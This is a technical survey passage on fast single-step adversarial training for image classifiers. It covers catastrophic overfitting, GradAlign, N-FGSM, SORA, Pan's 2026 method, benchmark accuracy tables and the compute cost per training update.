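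Real networks behave like this. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with one-step attacks of different sizes. Its accuracy was 38.17% at 3/255 and 91.33% at 5/255, even though an attacker allowed 5/255 could also have used the smaller perturbation. PGD reduced accuracy to below 0.2% at both sizes.

A penalty on $\lambda_{\max}$ can fail in a similar way, since it relies on a quadratic approximation instead of a linear one. It is arguably more vulnerable, because single-step training at least evaluates the loss at the end of the step, whereas $\lambda_{\max}$ depends only on derivatives at $x$.

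### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation in training to a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ box, which removes most of the variety. This did not reduce robust accuracy, which was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. With a step of $a\epsilon$ followed by clipping, the root-mean-square change per input number is

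$$\epsilon \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{a^2}{2} - \tfrac{a^3}{6}}$$

At the recommended $a = 1.25$ this is $0.89\epsilon$, or about 7/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. At $a = 2$, the setting that collapsed in the table, it is the full $\epsilon$. As a check, they trained with a plain step of 7/255 and no random start, stopping early, and got 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start.

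A shorter step only postpones the problem. At a budget of 10/255, training with the random start still collapsed to 0%. The explanation also fits poorly with N-FGSM, a later method that doubles the initial noise and omits the clipping, because its perturbations are longer yet it collapses less often. Teymourian and colleagues conclude that variety does matter, specifically in step size, since a network can learn to appear robust at one fixed distance but not easily at many.

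Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined how the weights change during the collapse. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this path, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%. Minimising the loss therefore puts almost no pressure on the weights to undo the collapse.

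### Penalising misaligned gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that keeps the linear approximation accurate:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{\eta} \left[ 1 - \cos\left( \nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta) \right) \right]$$

where $\eta$ is uniform random noise within the budget. The network still trains on one-step adversarial examples. The penalty's job is to make sure that those examples are close to the worst ones.

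This formula depends only on the direction of the gradients. With two classes, the loss gradient at any point is a multiple of the gradient of the lead, so multiplying the logits by a constant leaves $\Omega$ unchanged. A network cannot lower $\Omega$ by becoming more confident, as it can with $\lambda_{\max}$. But even a very sensitive linear model has $\Omega = 0$, so the penalty gives no robustness without the attack.

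GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. But its double backpropagation made training take about three times as long as plain single-step training, or roughly six times as long as ordinary training. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that aligning the logits instead of the gradients halved the training time and gave better results, and that adding noise to the images without any alignment term was also enough to prevent the collapse.

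The penalty is also less dependable on other data. Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty weights on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and accuracy under PGD never exceeded 9%.

### The fast methods of 2025 and 2026

Fast methods are hard to compare across papers because the networks, schedules and data differ. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) removed these differences by training 21 methods on the same networks for 100 epochs, without extra data. Pan's later method follows the same protocol. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

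| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 117 minutes |
| Free | 44.34% | 33 minutes |
| Single step, random start | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| NuAT (2021) | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| LIET (2025) | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| Pan (2026) | 50.45% | 63 minutes |

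Averaging the weights over training improves the multi-step result by six points with almost no extra computation, and this gain is larger than most of the differences between methods. The averaged version is therefore the right baseline, and three fast methods come within half a point of it while taking 37% to 54% as long to train. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than multi-step PGD and was less robust than the averaged version.

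The protocol makes unstable methods look better than they are. It keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD on held-out images, so a run that collapses late is scored on its state before the collapse. Plain FGSM training gets 37.28% with this selection. Even with it, the random-start method had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs.

NuAT and Pan's method are closely related to the penalties in this field. Pan's loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus two terms that measure how far the logits move between the clean and the attacked image. One is the squared distance $\|z(x) - z(x+\delta)\|_2^2$. The other, taken from NuAT, is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of logit changes for the whole batch. The loss has no classification term for the attacked image. TRADES and virtual adversarial training have the same structure, but Pan's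 method measures the change differently and creates the attacked image with a single signed step along the gradient of the labelled loss. A sensitivity penalty can therefore make a model robust with little compute, provided that it measures the change at an attacked point.

Half of Pan's runs collapsed without further protection. The remedy is to check accuracy under PGD on held-out images after each epoch and return to the averaged weights if accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best. None of the four runs with this check collapsed, though Pan notes that four runs cannot rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The method is sensitive to the threshold. With ten points instead of eight, the check triggered an epoch too late in one run, which ended at 7.94%.

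Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, uses second-order information to choose the length of the attack step. Let $g$ be the loss gradient at the random start, $p$ its sign, $H$ the Hessian of the loss and $g'$ the gradient after a step of $\alpha p$. In the quadratic approximation, the loss along $p$ changes by $\alpha\|g\|_1 + \frac{1}{2}\alpha^2 p^\top H p$. If the curvature is negative, this is largest at

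$$\alpha^* = \frac{\|g\|_1}{-\,p^\top H p} = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p^\top g' / \|g\|_1}$$

where the second form follows from $g' \approx g + \alpha H p$. Training already computes $g$ for the attack, and $g'$ comes from extending the backward pass for the weights to the input, so the estimate is nearly free. SORA replaces the numerator with a constant, averages the ratio over past batches and draws a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each input number.

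SORA detects the danger only because it compares gradients a whole step apart. In a ReLU network, the exact Hessian at a point equals $F(x)$, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the local quadratic approximation would never indicate that the step should be shorter.

On CIFAR-10, SORA is about as robust as N-FGSM, but it is more stable with fixed settings. On PathMNIST, it kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method is no longer fast if it needs several runs to find workable settings. The same standard should apply to a Fisher penalty whose weight needs tuning.

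### The highest robust accuracies

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The record for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is at least 70.69%, which *Auto-ART* reports for a 2023 entry. This is about 20 points above the best results in the table of fast methods.

Much of that gap comes from data. Pan and Yao note that leading entries increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images. RobustBench lists an 18-layer network trained with 100 million of them at 58.50%, eight points above the best ResNet-18 results without extra data. The remaining 12 points come from a combination of larger networks, better data and better training, and no published comparison cleanly separates their effects. Size alone seems to add little, since in Teymourian and colleagues' experiments without extra data, replacing a ResNet-18 with a much wider 28-layer network raised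 the score of ten-step training only from 46.46% to 47.17%. Pan and Yao also warn that using so many generated images may weaken the separation between training and test data and inflate the scores.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the record robust accuracy is at least 56.12%, reached by the adversarially trained Swin Transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Their gradient penalty came within five points of that without using an attack.

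No attack-free method has come that close on CIFAR-10, where the curvature penalty CURE scored 38.50%. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard's $\ell_\infty$ ranking and treats them all as adversarially trained. If that is correct, all the leading entries among them used attacks in training.

### Passes per update

Teymourian and colleagues counted the passes for each kind of adversarial training and tested the results with AutoAttack, using an 18-layer PreActResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last four rows add the compute needed for the Fisher methods from earlier, for ten classes.

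| Training | Backward passes per update | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.00% |
| Free | 1 per replay | 42.23% |
| Single step, random start | 2 | 42.48% |
| SORA | 2 | 43.83% |
| NuAT | 2, with 4 forward passes | 45.90% |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 42.30% |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 46.15% |
| Trace of $F(x)$, one sample | 2, one of them double | No result |
| Virtual adversarial training | 3 | No result |
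| $\lambda_{\max}$, one power step | 4 | No result |
| Exact $\lambda_{\max}$ | 13 | No result |

Only the trace penalty needs as few passes as single-step training, and it is still slower because it uses double backpropagation. The gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is also slower than single-step training, and on ImageNet it saved time only relative to training with a three-step attack. Collapse may not be an obstacle to single-step training on ImageNet, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none at perturbation sizes of 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM.

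Training on a three-step attack takes the same four passes as a $\lambda_{\max}$ penalty. Even going from one step to two can make training much more stable. On the wider 28-layer network, single-step training with a random start collapsed to 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two-step training reached 42.69%.
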